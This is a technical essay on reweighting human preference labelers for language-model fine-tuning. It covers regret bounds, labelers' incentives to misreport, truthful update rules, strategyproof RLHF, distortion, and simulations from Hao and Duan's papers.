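If there are no outcomes, the average labeler's loss is the only one of these targets that a developer can be sure to match. When outcomes are available, a harder target is worth using if its advantage per slot, multiplied by the number of slots, exceeds the extra regret. In a short run with a few labelers, the best single labeler is often the better target by this test. It is also a sensible target when labelers may misreport, since most known schemes that reward honesty use it.

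The best fixed mix makes more sense when labelers are honest, about equally accurate and prone to different mistakes. Separate targets for each topic are better when labelers clearly differ in expertise and each topic appears in enough slots. The specialist guarantee suits an open crowd best, since hardly anyone in such a crowd answers everything and the guarantee doesn't require any labeler to have a complete record.

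A target that allows switches suits cases where a labeler's accuracy changes over time, as it may when a driver moves to another city and doesn't know the traffic there. The developer should first check whether the prompts have changed rather than the labelers. If medical questions have become more common, separate weights for each topic will preserve what he has learned about each labeler, while fixed share will have to shift the weight again whenever the subject changes back.

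A benchmark that picks the best labeler separately for each prompt is useful only as a diagnostic. If its loss is high, nobody in the pool knew the answers, and the developer needs different labelers. A low loss is less informative, because in a large pool somebody will usually be right by chance.

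## Labelers who report something other than what they believe

Because the benchmark scores each labeler on his beliefs, a scheme may have to compete with knowledge that the best labeler never reported. Strategic regret, which is measured against those beliefs, therefore has two parts:

strategic regret = (scheme's loss − lowest loss from any labeler's reports) + (lowest loss from any labeler's reports − lowest loss from any labeler's beliefs)

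The first part is ordinary regret, the only part the bounds so far limit. The second is the loss due to misreporting, which is zero when every labeler is honest.

Suppose that on every prompt, all the labelers give the same response a probability of 0.8 of being better, and it is better 80% of the time. Honest labels have an average loss of 0.16. If everyone reports 1 instead, the average loss rises to 0.20, and no choice of weights can remove the extra 0.04 per prompt. Misreporting can also help. The cautious labeler from earlier, who always gives the better response 0.6, would reduce his loss from 0.16 to 0.09 by exaggerating to 0.7.

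People sometimes misreport when they stand to gain. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) mention in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* that the winner of a 2017 forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, admitted to skewing his predictions. Hao and Duan cite workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work. Neither case involves preference labels, so it is hard to say how common misreporting is in preference labeling.

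### When labelers want raw weight

Work on forecasters who want influence over an online scheme goes back to Roughgarden and Schrijvers's *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017). As Freeman and colleagues describe it, the experts in that paper care about their raw weights. The problem is fairly simple for such experts under a proper loss, because a standard multiplicative update solves it. Roughgarden and Schrijvers therefore focused on the absolute loss, which isn't proper.

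Hao and Duan's labelers also want raw weight, added up over all the slots. Rewarding accuracy isn't enough to keep them honest. In an example from Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, a labeler gets a weight of 1 if his report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. If he believes the outcome has a 0.6 chance of being 1 rather than 0, he expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6, but he can raise that to 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

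Their own update avoids this, by an argument with four premises:

1. A labeler wants the largest possible expected total of his raw weights.
2. He believes that an outcome will be 1 with probability b.
3. The update multiplies his raw weight by 1 − α × loss, so his expected weight falls in a straight line as his expected loss rises.
4. The squared loss is proper, so he expects the lowest loss when he reports b.

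If a slot has one prompt and he reports p, this gives

expected new raw weight = old raw weight × [1 − α(p − b)² − αb(1 − b)]

which is largest at p = b. With a belief of 0.8 and a step size of 0.5, he expects to keep 92% of his weight by being honest and 91.9% by reporting 0.85. With several prompts, the update uses the average loss, so the same reasoning applies to each prompt.

Hao and Duan then extend the argument to the whole run. Each later weight is a multiple of the current one, so they conclude that a misreport now can only reduce the weights that follow.

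That last step also needs the assumption that today's outcome gives the labeler no information about how well he will do later. Suppose a run has three slots, and a driver thinks there is a 50% chance of congestion in the first. If there is congestion, he will know that a road has closed and will be certain about the second slot, and if there isn't, his belief about the second slot will be 0.5 again. His weight is worth more to him after congestion, because he expects to lose none of it in the next slot. With a step size of 0.5, his best first report is therefore about 0.516 rather than 0.5. Komiyama and colleagues state the missing assumption in their own work and call it belief independence.

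The argument also doesn't cover the final slot. The labeler's report there affects only a weight that his total leaves out, so he does equally well whatever he reports. This can add at most 1 to the regret.

Errors in the outcomes can also make a labeler's best report differ from their belief. If the traffic data are wrong with probability ε, the labeler does best by reporting the chance that the data will show a 1, which is b + ε(1 − 2b). For a belief b of 0.8 and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.74. Hao and Duan point out that the shift is never larger than ε.

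### Why exponential weights reward exaggeration

Exponential weights multiply a labeler's raw weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate. The loss is still proper, but each additional unit of loss reduces the weight by less than the one before. A labeler can therefore raise his expected weight with a riskier report that makes his small losses smaller and his large losses larger.

Honesty fails the test for every belief except 0, 0.5 and 1. With one prompt per slot, the report that maximizes expected raw weight satisfies

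p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − b) × e^(η(2p − 1))

At a rate of 0.5, a labeler who believes 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.85. This raises his expected raw weight after the slot only slightly, from 0.9294 with an honest report to 0.9304.

In their 2026 paper, Hao and Duan prove only that exponential weights are not truthful. Whether the regret grows in proportion to T depends on the rate, and they don't prove that it does, although they later refer to non-vanishing regret for all three rules they compare with theirs.

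Suppose the rate η stays at 0.5 and every labeler correctly believes 0.8. If they all want raw weight, they all report 0.85. The label then loses an extra 0.0025 per prompt, and the strategic regret grows in proportion to T. But if the developer sets η in proportion to 1/√T, the exaggeration shrinks as the planned run gets longer. The exaggeration is never more than η/4, and shifting a report by that much changes its squared loss by at most η/2. Over T slots the total change in loss is at most ηT/2, which is of order √T, so the strategic regret still vanishes.

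The fixed rate gave exponential weights their fast guarantee of 2 ln N. The developer can't rely on that guarantee when labelers want raw weight, but a smaller rate still gives him roughly what Hao and Duan's update would.

### The median and agreement weighting

Hao and Duan claimed in 2024 that the median isn't truthful, assuming that each labeler wants his own report to be the median. Under that assumption, if everyone else reports the same number, a labeler copies them because a different report can't be the median. Any common number can therefore be an equilibrium, whatever the labelers believe.

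The 2026 paper drops this proposition. Hao and Duan instead cite the classical result that the median encourages honesty, and they base their case against the median on its regret. Their conclusion still lists the median among the methods that "are not truthful", but they don't prove this.

The two accounts differ in what they assume a labeler wants. Suppose three labelers believe 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, so the median is 0.6 if they report honestly. If the third labeler wants his own report to be the median, he can report 0.5. If he wants the label to be close to his own belief, which is the aim the classical result assumes, he can't gain by misreporting. Any report above 0.6 leaves the label at 0.6, and any report below 0.6 moves it further from 0.9.

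Weighting by agreement gives labelers a reason to follow the crowd. In Hao and Duan's proof, a labeler votes for one of two responses, and expectation-maximization estimates how likely he is to be right. Suppose there are five labelers with an assumed reliability of 70%, and four of them choose A. The method estimates that the fifth labeler's vote has a 98.6% chance of being correct if he also chooses A, but only a 7.3% chance if he chooses B. He therefore gets a higher estimated reliability by choosing A, even if he is almost sure that B is better.

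The proof uses an odd definition of honesty, under which a labeler who thinks A has a 70% chance of being the better response votes for A with probability 0.7. The conclusion doesn't depend on this definition, because a labeler who always votes for the response he thinks is better would still gain by voting with a majority he disagrees with.

### Why influence depends on share

Hao and Duan say their labelers seek raw weight because they want influence, but raw weight measures influence poorly. Freeman and colleagues point out that doubling everyone's raw weight leaves the scheme's predictions unchanged, so it shouldn't make anyone better off. Doubling also leaves Hao and Duan's weighted average unchanged.

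It would make sense for labelers to maximize their raw weight if the developer paid them in proportion to it. But raw weights never rise under this update, so pay would tend to fall over time even for good labelers. In the version with one report per slot, a labeler's weight falls only when the developer asks him and he makes an error, so a labeler who wanted to maximize his raw weight would prefer never to be asked.

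The truthfulness result fails if labelers instead want a larger share of the total weight, as Freeman and colleagues showed for the same update in 2020. In their example, every labeler starts with a weight of 1, one labeler believes 0.5, and all the others report 0. They prove that with at least three labelers, the one who believes 0.5 can increase his expected share by reporting more than 0.5. For three labelers and a step size of 0.5, his best report is about 0.53.

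This is because his share also depends on how much weight the others lose. Each of the other two loses half his weight if the outcome is 1 and nothing if it is 0. A given amount of raw weight therefore gives him a larger share when the outcome is 1, so he tries to keep more of his weight in that case and accepts a larger loss if it is 0.

The general formula shows how far he will go. Let S₁ and S₀ be the others' total raw weight after an outcome of 1 or 0, and let W₁ and W₀ be the whole pool's. The report that maximizes his expected share in the next slot satisfies

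p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − b) × (S₁ / S₀) × (W₀ / W₁)²

In the example, S₁/S₀ is 0.5 and W₀/W₁ is about 1.51. The right-hand side is then about 1.14, which gives a report of 0.533.

With smaller steps, the outcome has less effect on these totals, and the incentive to misreport shrinks. In a run of 100 slots with three labelers, Hao and Duan's formula sets the step size at about 0.1, and the best report in the same example is only 0.508.

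### What remains of the two theorems

The regret theorems in both papers start from the truthfulness result. Hao and Duan use it to replace every report with the corresponding belief before proving the bound. If labelers want a larger share, that replacement isn't valid, and the proof then bounds only ordinary regret, which compares the scheme with the labeler whose reports were best.

The damage is limited for labelers who look one slot ahead. One update can't reduce any total weight by more than a factor of 1 − α, so each of the three ratios in the formula (counting the squared one twice) is at most 1/(1 − α). It follows that

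distance between best report and belief ≤ ¾ ln(1 / (1 − α))

which is about 0.75α when the step size is small. For 5 labelers and 100 slots, the limit is just under 0.1.

Moving a report by some distance changes its squared loss by at most twice that distance. Over a long run, misreporting therefore adds at most about 1.5αT to the regret. With Hao and Duan's step size, this is about 1.41 √(T ln N), added to their bound of 2.12 √(T ln N) for honest reports. The strategic regret is therefore at most about 3.5 √(T ln N), so the regret per round still goes to zero as T grows.

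The papers' claim of exact truthfulness is therefore wrong for labelers who want a larger share of the label. Their claim about the rate still holds for labelers who look one slot ahead, but proving it requires this extra argument and a larger constant.

### The Weighted-Score Update

Freeman and colleagues had also published a repair, which they call the Weighted-Score Update. It works on shares directly:

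new share = old share × [1 − η × (labeler's loss − pool's weighted average loss)]

Here η is the step size. A labeler gains share when his loss is below the average and loses share when it is above. The gains and losses cancel, so the shares always add up to 1. The developer therefore never has to divide by a total, the step that created the incentive to misreport.

To see why the rule is truthful, separate the labeler's own loss from everyone else's. If his share is s, then

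new share = s × [1 − η(1 − s) × own loss + η × (sum of the others' losses, each multiplied by that labeler's share)]

The labeler can't affect the last term. His own loss enters only as a term multiplied by a fixed negative number, so he maximizes his expected new share by minimizing his expected loss. With squared loss, he does this by reporting his belief, whatever the others do.

The table applies both rules to the labeler who believes 0.5 while two others report 0, with a step size of 0.5.

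| Report | Expected raw weight, Hao and Duan's update | Expected share, Hao and Duan's update | Expected share, Weighted-Score Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8750 | 0.3855 | 0.3611 |
| 0.53 | 0.8746 | 0.3857 | 0.3610 |
| 0.60 | 0.8700 | 0.3850 | 0.3600 |

Honesty is best in the second and fourth columns. In the third, he gains 0.0002 by reporting 0.53.

The rule comes from a form of betting in which people stake money on their forecasts and the organizer divides the stakes according to accuracy. Here each labeler stakes a fraction of his share, called the step size. Freeman and colleagues found that labelers can't safely stake all of it, because one bad forecast could shrink a good labeler's share so much that he would take a long time to recover.

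Labelers who look one slot ahead report honestly, so the earlier bound of 2 √(T ln N) for this rule also applies to strategic regret. The bound holds whether the developer picks one labeler's report at random or, as Hao and Duan do, uses the weighted average as the label.

Hao and Duan cite this work in 2026, but they write that existing schemes for strategic workers rely on payments, cover only one-shot or offline settings, or lack guarantees of vanishing regret. None of these descriptions fits the Weighted-Score Update, which uses no payments, runs online with several labelers, and has a proven regret bound.

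### Labelers who look further ahead

Under the Weighted-Score Update, labelers who plan further ahead don't always do best by reporting exactly what they believe. In Freeman and colleagues' counterexample, two labelers start with equal shares, and the first cares only about his share after two slots. His beliefs are 0.7 in the first slot and 0.6 in the second, while the other labeler reports 0.4 and then 0.

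He expects to gain share in the second slot, in proportion to s(1 − s), where s is his share at that point. The expected gain is largest when s is one half, so a change in his share in either direction during the first slot reduces that gain. He can make the change smaller by reporting slightly less than 0.7. At a step size of 0.5, his best first report is about 0.694, which raises his expected final share by about 0.000004. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether other cases offer larger gains.

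How much this matters depends on how sharply one report can change a labeler's prospects. At one extreme, a contest picks the forecaster with the lowest total loss. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 0.5, and Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. By forecasting 0 or 1, she can raise her chance of winning from zero to one half.

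Frongillo and colleagues study follow the regularized leader, a family of methods that react less sharply. These methods favor forecasters with low losses but add a term that prevents a single result from changing the shares too much. Exponential weights are a well-known example.

Frongillo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, these methods are approximately truthful in a strong sense. For some small distance γ, every report further than γ from a forecaster's belief is worse for him than some other report, whatever the other forecasters do. A weaker definition would require only that honesty be almost as good for a forecaster as the best lie. A developer could meet that requirement by choosing forecasters nearly at random, which would leave them little reason to be honest or dishonest. The stronger definition limits how far reports stray from beliefs, so it also limits how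 much accuracy the developer loses.

This gives strategic regret of order √T for labelers who value their chances of selection in any combination of future slots. They only have to avoid reports that are always worse than some alternative, which they can do without predicting what the others will do. Vanishing regret therefore doesn't require exact honesty, which weakens the main objection to exponential weights.

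Freeman and colleagues had proposed a lottery that gets exact honesty from labelers who plan ahead, but they couldn't prove that its regret vanishes. In 2025, Komiyama and colleagues proved this for a related lottery with the same property. In their lottery, the developer does the following before each choice.

1. For every past slot, he draws one labeler at random.
2. He gives that labeler a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × the labeler's loss in that slot.
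3. He adds up the points and picks the labeler with the fewest, using a small random number to break ties.

A labeler's report for a slot affects only his own chance of getting a penalty point for that slot, and an extra point can never help him. That chance increases linearly with a proper loss, so he minimizes it by reporting his belief. This holds for whichever future slot he cares about, as long as he believes the slots are independent.

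Finding the best labeler takes longer with the lottery. Suppose one of five labelers loses 0.1 less per slot than each of the others, and typical losses are around 0.2. After 8,800 slots, he should have about 44 fewer penalty points than any given rival, but the standard deviation of that difference is also about 44. The Weighted-Score Update would by then give him more than 99.9% of the weight, if reports were honest and the step size were chosen for a run of that length.

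When everyone reports, the regret of Komiyama and colleagues' lottery is of order √(TN) log T, so it grows with √N instead of √(ln N), where N is the number of labelers. For 50 labelers, √N is about 3.6 times √(ln N), and for 6,400 it is about 27 times. They suspect that no exactly truthful scheme can avoid growth of order √(TN), but they haven't proved it.

For a developer who mainly wants accurate labels, that is a lot to give up to remove the last small incentive to misreport. Approximate truthfulness already keeps the regret at order √T, and the known gains from planning ahead under the Weighted-Score Update are tiny. All these results assume that labelers care about their weight or their chance of selection, not about what the resulting model will do.

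## What "best" means when a preference has no correct answer

The benchmark needs an outcome for every pair of responses. In 2024, Hao and Duan took these outcomes from customers' experience, and in 2026 they limited themselves to questions about physical facts that someone can check later. Customers' experience covers almost any task but leaves the outcome vague. Limiting the questions to checkable facts makes the outcome clear, but it excludes most of the tasks for which developers need preference labels.

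### Customers and sensors as judges

Customers can judge stories, summaries and advice, which sensors can't. But a customer normally sees only one response, and the updated model may give him neither of the two that the labelers compared. To find out which of those two responses was better, the developer would have to show a customer both and ask him to choose, which would produce another preference label from another person. Hao and Duan also don't specify whether the outcome is a single customer's choice or most customers' choice, and the best labeler may depend on which it is.

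Indirect evidence has a similar problem. A support answer may work for a customer, but that doesn't show how well the other answer would have worked. The developer could randomly assign the two answers to many customers and compare the success rates, but doing this for every pair would be expensive.

Hao and Duan (2026) add questions about radio channels to those about traffic. One of their prompts is whether a 3.5 GHz channel is idle at a given place and time. The developer can check afterwards by decoding acknowledgment packets or looking up the channel's use in a database. The answer is the same for everyone, so a labeler's probability is a real forecast, and its squared loss measures how accurate it was.

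Whether a channel is idle or busy is hardly a matter of preference. If two labelers disagree about it, one of them is wrong, whereas two people who prefer different stories can both be right. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks don't allow anyone to check labels this way. Developers collect preference labels mainly for tasks they can't check, so they have the least need for them on tasks where the benchmark is clearest.

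Checkable outcomes also make the combined label less useful. At the end of each slot, the developer has the right answer to every prompt in it and could train the next model on those answers, which have zero loss. Hao and Duan use the answers only to reweight the labelers.

### Stating a preference and making a forecast

A labeler can say which response he prefers from his own taste, but to say which one users will prefer, he has to know something about other people. Hao and Duan use one number for both, the labeler's private preference, which they also treat as his probability that the outcome will be 1. This does no harm with traffic. With stories, the two can differ, because a labeler who hates puns may still be fairly sure that most users will enjoy them.

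Suppose 60% of users prefer response A to response B on every prompt. The table shows the average squared loss from four possible reports, depending on how the developer defines the outcome.

| Reported probability for A | Outcome is one random user's choice | Outcome is the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the outcome is one random user's choice, the best report is 0.6, the share of users who prefer A. A labeler who firmly prefers A and reports 1 does worse than someone who always reports 0.5, and one who firmly prefers B and reports 0 does worse still. If the outcome is the majority's choice, the labeler who reports 1 gets a perfect score, but may know nothing about users and just share their most common taste.

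Intermediate definitions give other probabilities. If the developer asks three users and goes with the majority, A wins 64.8% of the time, and with 101 users it wins about 98% of the time. Labelers therefore need to know how the developer will determine the outcome before they can forecast it.

With one random user per prompt, labelers do best on the benchmark by predicting the population. Suppose a pool has a forecaster who always reports 0.6, an A-preferrer who always reports 1 and a B-preferrer who always reports 0, and each slot has enough prompts to keep their losses near the averages in the table. After 100 slots with Hao and Duan's step size, the forecaster has 82% of the weight, the A-preferrer has 16% and the B-preferrer has 2%, even though he reported his own preference honestly.

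The labeler could have kept his weight by reporting 0.6. The truthfulness result for labelers who want raw weight is about beliefs, so it gives him a reason to forecast honestly, whatever he prefers. His own preference for B then never enters the data.

Reweighting can also worsen the labels from a pool that already represents the users well. In a pool of ten labelers, say six always report 1 for A and four always report 0. Their uniform average is 0.6, the best possible label, with a loss of 0.24, while each individual's loss is at least 0.40. After 100 slots of reweighting, the label is 0.97 and its loss is about 0.38. The regret is negative throughout, so the scheme easily meets the benchmark even though its labels get worse.

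A developer can avoid this by asking labelers explicitly for forecasts, but some may assume that everyone shares their taste. The users can change too. If training on these labels makes the model favor A, and half the users who prefer B leave, the share of users who prefer A rises from 60% to 75%. A labeler who correctly forecasts the remaining users' preferences will gain weight, and the people who left will have no effect on the outcomes.

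### Dictators and instruments

Matching the best single labeler can look undemocratic. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a decision, a voting rule is dictatorial if it always selects one particular voter's favorite. Similarly, a scheme that gives one labeler almost all the weight produces labels that almost entirely reflect that labeler's preferences.

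One reply is that a labeler asked to forecast is estimating users' preferences rather than voting for his own. His forecasts gain weight when they match what users choose, much as a polling firm gains clients by predicting elections. In the 60% example, following the best forecaster gives a label of 0.6, which is much better than a label of 1 at reflecting the users who prefer B.

This reply holds as long as the outcomes come from the people the model serves and someone in the pool forecasts them. It doesn't hold for the pool of ten, where nobody forecasts them and the weight moves to the larger faction.

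It also assumes that the forecaster doesn't care what the model does. Suppose the labeler with 82% of the weight wants the model to produce B. In the last slot he has no future weight to protect, so he can report 0 instead of 0.6, which moves the label from 0.65 to 0.16. Hao and Duan's labelers would gain nothing from this, because they want only weight.

### Total welfare as a target

Even a perfect forecaster reports only how many users prefer A, and the option most users prefer may not be the one that benefits users most overall. Suppose the 60% who prefer A value it at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. The average value is 0.40 for A and 0.66 for B. A developer who wants to maximize total welfare, meaning the sum of these values over all users, should choose B, even though the forecaster correctly reports that most users prefer A.

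*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses average welfare across the labelers as the target and assumes that the labelers represent the population. Each of k labelers compares a fixed set of response pairs once, and there are no outcomes to check the answers against. The paper contrasts its labelers, who care about the final model, with Hao and Duan's, who want to influence the estimate of preferences. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can get a model he likes better, on average, by answering as if he had different preferences.

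One of the paper's examples shows how a labeler can gain by misreporting. Responses have two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The first labeler values only detail and the second values only warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so a method that maximizes total value chooses A. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike warmth as much as he likes detail. His reported value for A is then 0, so the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the method chooses B, which he prefers.

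One strategic labeler can do far more damage than this. In another of the paper's examples, with numbers added, ten labelers get a combined value of about 9.9 from A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gets 0.1 from B and nothing from A. B also has a feature that nobody cares about, but the eleventh labeler claims to value it ten times as strongly as any other labeler values anything. The method then chooses B, which gains him 0.1 and reduces the total value from about 9.9 to 0.1.

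He can exaggerate this way without stating a number. In the Bradley-Terry model, people with a mild preference often pick the response they like less, so he only has to choose with almost perfect consistency. The example depends on a method that lets one person's preference count as much as ten milder ones, so limiting the strength of any one preference would reduce the damage.

### The price of a strategyproof method

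Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labelers, no matter how much data it has. The proof turns a voting problem into a training problem and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a deterministic strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible results must be a dictatorship.

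With ten labelers, the dictator's favorite response may be worth 1 to him and almost nothing to anyone else, while another response is worth almost 1 to all ten. Choosing his favorite then gives about a tenth of the possible welfare. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help when every labeler has a different favorite that no one else values. A rule that always chooses between the same two responses can also be strategyproof, but both responses may be nearly worthless to everyone.

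This is consistent with work on forecasting that achieves both honest reports and vanishing regret. In that work, the developer can check each report against an outcome, and the labelers want to be selected or given weight. When the question is how much a person values a response, only that person can provide the answer, and they have a stake in how the developer uses it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a three-step method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate of a labeler's preferences.

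1. From each labeler's choices, the developer estimates how much he values each feature, with a range of plausible values around the estimate.
2. For each feature, the developer takes the median across labelers. Because the estimates have ranges, this gives a set of possible medians.
3. The developer chooses the model whose value is highest when he assumes the worst case in that set.

The guarantee requires that the developer can raise or lower each feature independently. In that case, if he knew the labelers' values exactly, he would maximize every feature with a positive median and minimize every feature with a negative one. A labeler who likes warmth can't gain by exaggerating, because his honest report is already positive. In real responses, though, features often conflict, as detail does with brevity.

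With limited data, labelers still have a small incentive to misreport. For d features and n comparisons per labeler, this incentive shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons are informative about every model the developer might choose. With k labelers, the welfare shortfall is supposed to be of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where the second term is also multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the best model. The shortfall would therefore approach zero as the number of labelers grows, provided the number of comparisons from each grows much faster.

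The first term seems to need another assumption, because it relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of labelers grows. If 60% of people value a feature at 0.1 and 40% value it at −0.9, the mean is −0.3, but the median of a large pool is 0.1. The method would then add as much of the feature as possible, even though adding as little as possible would maximize welfare, and more labelers wouldn't correct this. The median plausibly approaches the mean when the population is symmetric, but not when a minority's strong preferences oppose a majority's mild ones.

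Payments can also discourage misreporting. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a provider that fine-tunes a model for several customers. They find that rules that maximize welfare usually give customers a reason to misreport, and they extend Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments to remove that reason. In the standard version, each person pays for the loss his participation causes the others. In the example with detail and warmth, lying would gain the first labeler 0.25 but cost him 0.5.

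### Perfect forecasts and average welfare

Preference training can fall short of the best achievable average utility even when everyone is honest and the developer has unlimited data. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this shortfall by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses according to an individual Bradley-Terry model. A parameter β determines how reliably choices follow utilities. If β is 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

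If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5.

The example behind this limit also applies to the best labeler. Let β be 5, and suppose 20% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The majority's preference is weak, so they often choose the special response, and every pair splits the users almost evenly. A perfect forecaster therefore reports 0.5 every time. A scheme that follows this forecaster has essentially no regret, but nobody could tell from its labels that the special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the rest.

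Current training methods can do worse than the limit. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO, which Hao and Duan use, as equivalent to RLHF with a separate reward model. For large β, the distortion of either is at least about β, roughly twice the limit. If the tuned model has to stay close to the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve a response that the tuned model can almost never produce, because the fitted scores may then rank the remaining responses wrongly.

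Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches the limit exactly. It searches for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats on average in direct comparisons. The result therefore depends on the method as well as the labels, but no method can find the special response in the example from one comparison per user.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that gives different groups of users different mixes of responses. It guarantees every group the same limit on distortion, even when the groups overlap, as long as the developer defines the groups in advance and can see who belongs to each. If almost everyone in a group shares a favorite that the model is free to produce, that group's distortion approaches 1.

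A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure welfare. The method's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test is small, but it suggests that a single label may be the wrong goal when users differ in ways the developer can observe. In the 60% example, the developer could give B to the people who like it, which would require separate outcomes for each group.

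*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines what causes the welfare shortfall for individual participants and groups, which an average can hide.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Even questions with a correct answer can have faulty outcomes, because sensors fail and packets arrive corrupted. Hao and Duan assume in 2026 that each recorded outcome is wrong with probability at most ε, independently of the reports. They show that

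expected regret per slot ≤ 3 √(ln N / (2T)) + 2ε

A wrong outcome changes any squared loss by at most 1. On average, errors can therefore change the scheme's total loss by up to εT and the best labeler's by up to another εT. Over a long run, the first term of the bound vanishes, but the 2ε term remains, at 0.10 per slot with 5% errors. With 12.5% errors, it reaches 0.25, the most regret per slot that someone who always answers 0.5 could have.

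Errors can also make the wrong labeler look best. The cautious labeler from earlier, who always gives the better response 0.6, loses 0.16 per prompt, while the bold one, who is usually right, loses 0.0925. If 20% of the outcomes are wrong at random, their measured losses are about 0.20 and 0.24, because a wrong outcome usually raises the more confident labeler's loss more. The cautious labeler starts to look better once about 13% of the outcomes are wrong. At 20%, the scheme gives nearly all its weight to the cautious labeler over a long run, and the scheme's true regret stays near 0.07 per prompt.

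The 2ε bound on regret holds even if the errors depend on the reports, because its proof uses only the number of errors. The result that labelers stay close to honesty does require something like independence. If customers tend to fall for confident but false answers, a labeler who notices this gains weight by predicting their mistake.

Differences in taste don't fit this analysis. If we called A the correct answer in the 60% example and treated the other 40% of choices as errors, 2ε would be 0.80 per slot and the bound would be useless.

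### Better labels without a better model

Whether low regret improves the model depends partly on how the developer trains on the labels. With the DPO loss that Hao and Duan give, the developer has to use each combined label to pick one response as the winner. In the earlier example with four prompts, reweighting reduced the regret, but the reweighted label and the uniform average favored the same response on every prompt, so they would have produced identical training data.

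The opposite can happen near 0.5. If the outcome is 1, moving a label from 0.51 to 0.49 raises its loss by only 0.02 but changes which response wins.

An accurate label also indicates only which of two responses is better. If both give dangerous medical advice, the model learns to prefer the less dangerous one. Because regret is an average over the prompts in a slot, a completely wrong label on one critical prompt in a thousand adds only 0.001 to the slot's loss.

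Measures of the model itself can also miss damage. Hao and Duan's 2026 paper defines win-rate as the share of test prompts that the tuned model gets right and the original got wrong. If tuning corrected 10% of the answers and made another 15% wrong, the win-rate would be 10%, even though accuracy had fallen by five percentage points.

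## Experiments on labeler reweighting

Hao and Duan have tested their reweighting rule on simulated labelers and on radio receivers, but not on people who label preferences. Freeman and colleagues came closest to a human test when they ran the same update on football forecasts, along with their own truthful update and several others.

### Random labels for Reddit posts

In the 2024 simulation, a model wrote two summaries of each Reddit post, and Hao and Duan trained it with DPO. Each labeler's preference was a random number between 0 and 1, not a person's judgment of the summaries, and each outcome was a random 0 or 1. Every slot had 50 prompts.

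With 5 labelers and 100 slots, the more accurate labelers kept more of their raw weight. With 100 labelers, regret per slot fell toward zero under the reweighting rule as the runs got longer, but it stayed above zero and didn't fall under the uniform average or the median.

The result for the average and the median doesn't fit this description of the data. A labeler whose reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no relation to the outcomes, has an expected loss of 1/3 per prompt. The average of 100 such reports is always close to 0.5, so it loses only about 0.251. Even the luckiest of the 100 labelers would lose about 0.32 per prompt over 100 slots. The uniform average and the median would therefore each have a regret of about −0.07 per slot.

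For the regret to be positive, at least one labeler must have been far more accurate than he would have been by reporting at random. Hao and Duan don't explain how they made the labelers' accuracy differ, so it is hard to say how demanding the test was.

The Reddit posts also have no effect on the regret. The reports and outcomes don't depend on what the summaries say, so one could get the same regret figures without a language model. The paper doesn't report whether the trained model wrote better summaries.

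### Five simulated workers

The 2026 paper describes its simulated pool more precisely. The simulation has five workers and 20 prompts per slot, and each worker's report always lies within a fixed range of distances from the outcome. The losses in the table assume the distances are spread evenly over each range.

| Worker | Distance from the outcome | Average squared loss | Loss if one reversed his reports |
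|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.903 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.361 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.491 | 0.091 |
| 5 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.641 | 0.041 |

Worker 1's reports nearly match the correct answers. Worker 2 does about as well as someone who always reports 0.5, and the other three favor the wrong response on every prompt. Reversing Worker 5's reports would make him the second-best source in the pool.

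This pool suits the reweighting rule extremely well. The median is always worker 3's report, so it always favors the wrong response. The uniform average is typically 0.53 away from the outcome, so it nearly always favors the wrong response too. Over 500 slots, the losses in the table imply a total regret of about 139 for the average and 179 for the median, compared with about 17 for the reweighted label.

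Hao and Duan report that worker 1's share rises above 0.9 within the 500 slots. By the same arithmetic, it should pass that level after about 190 slots.

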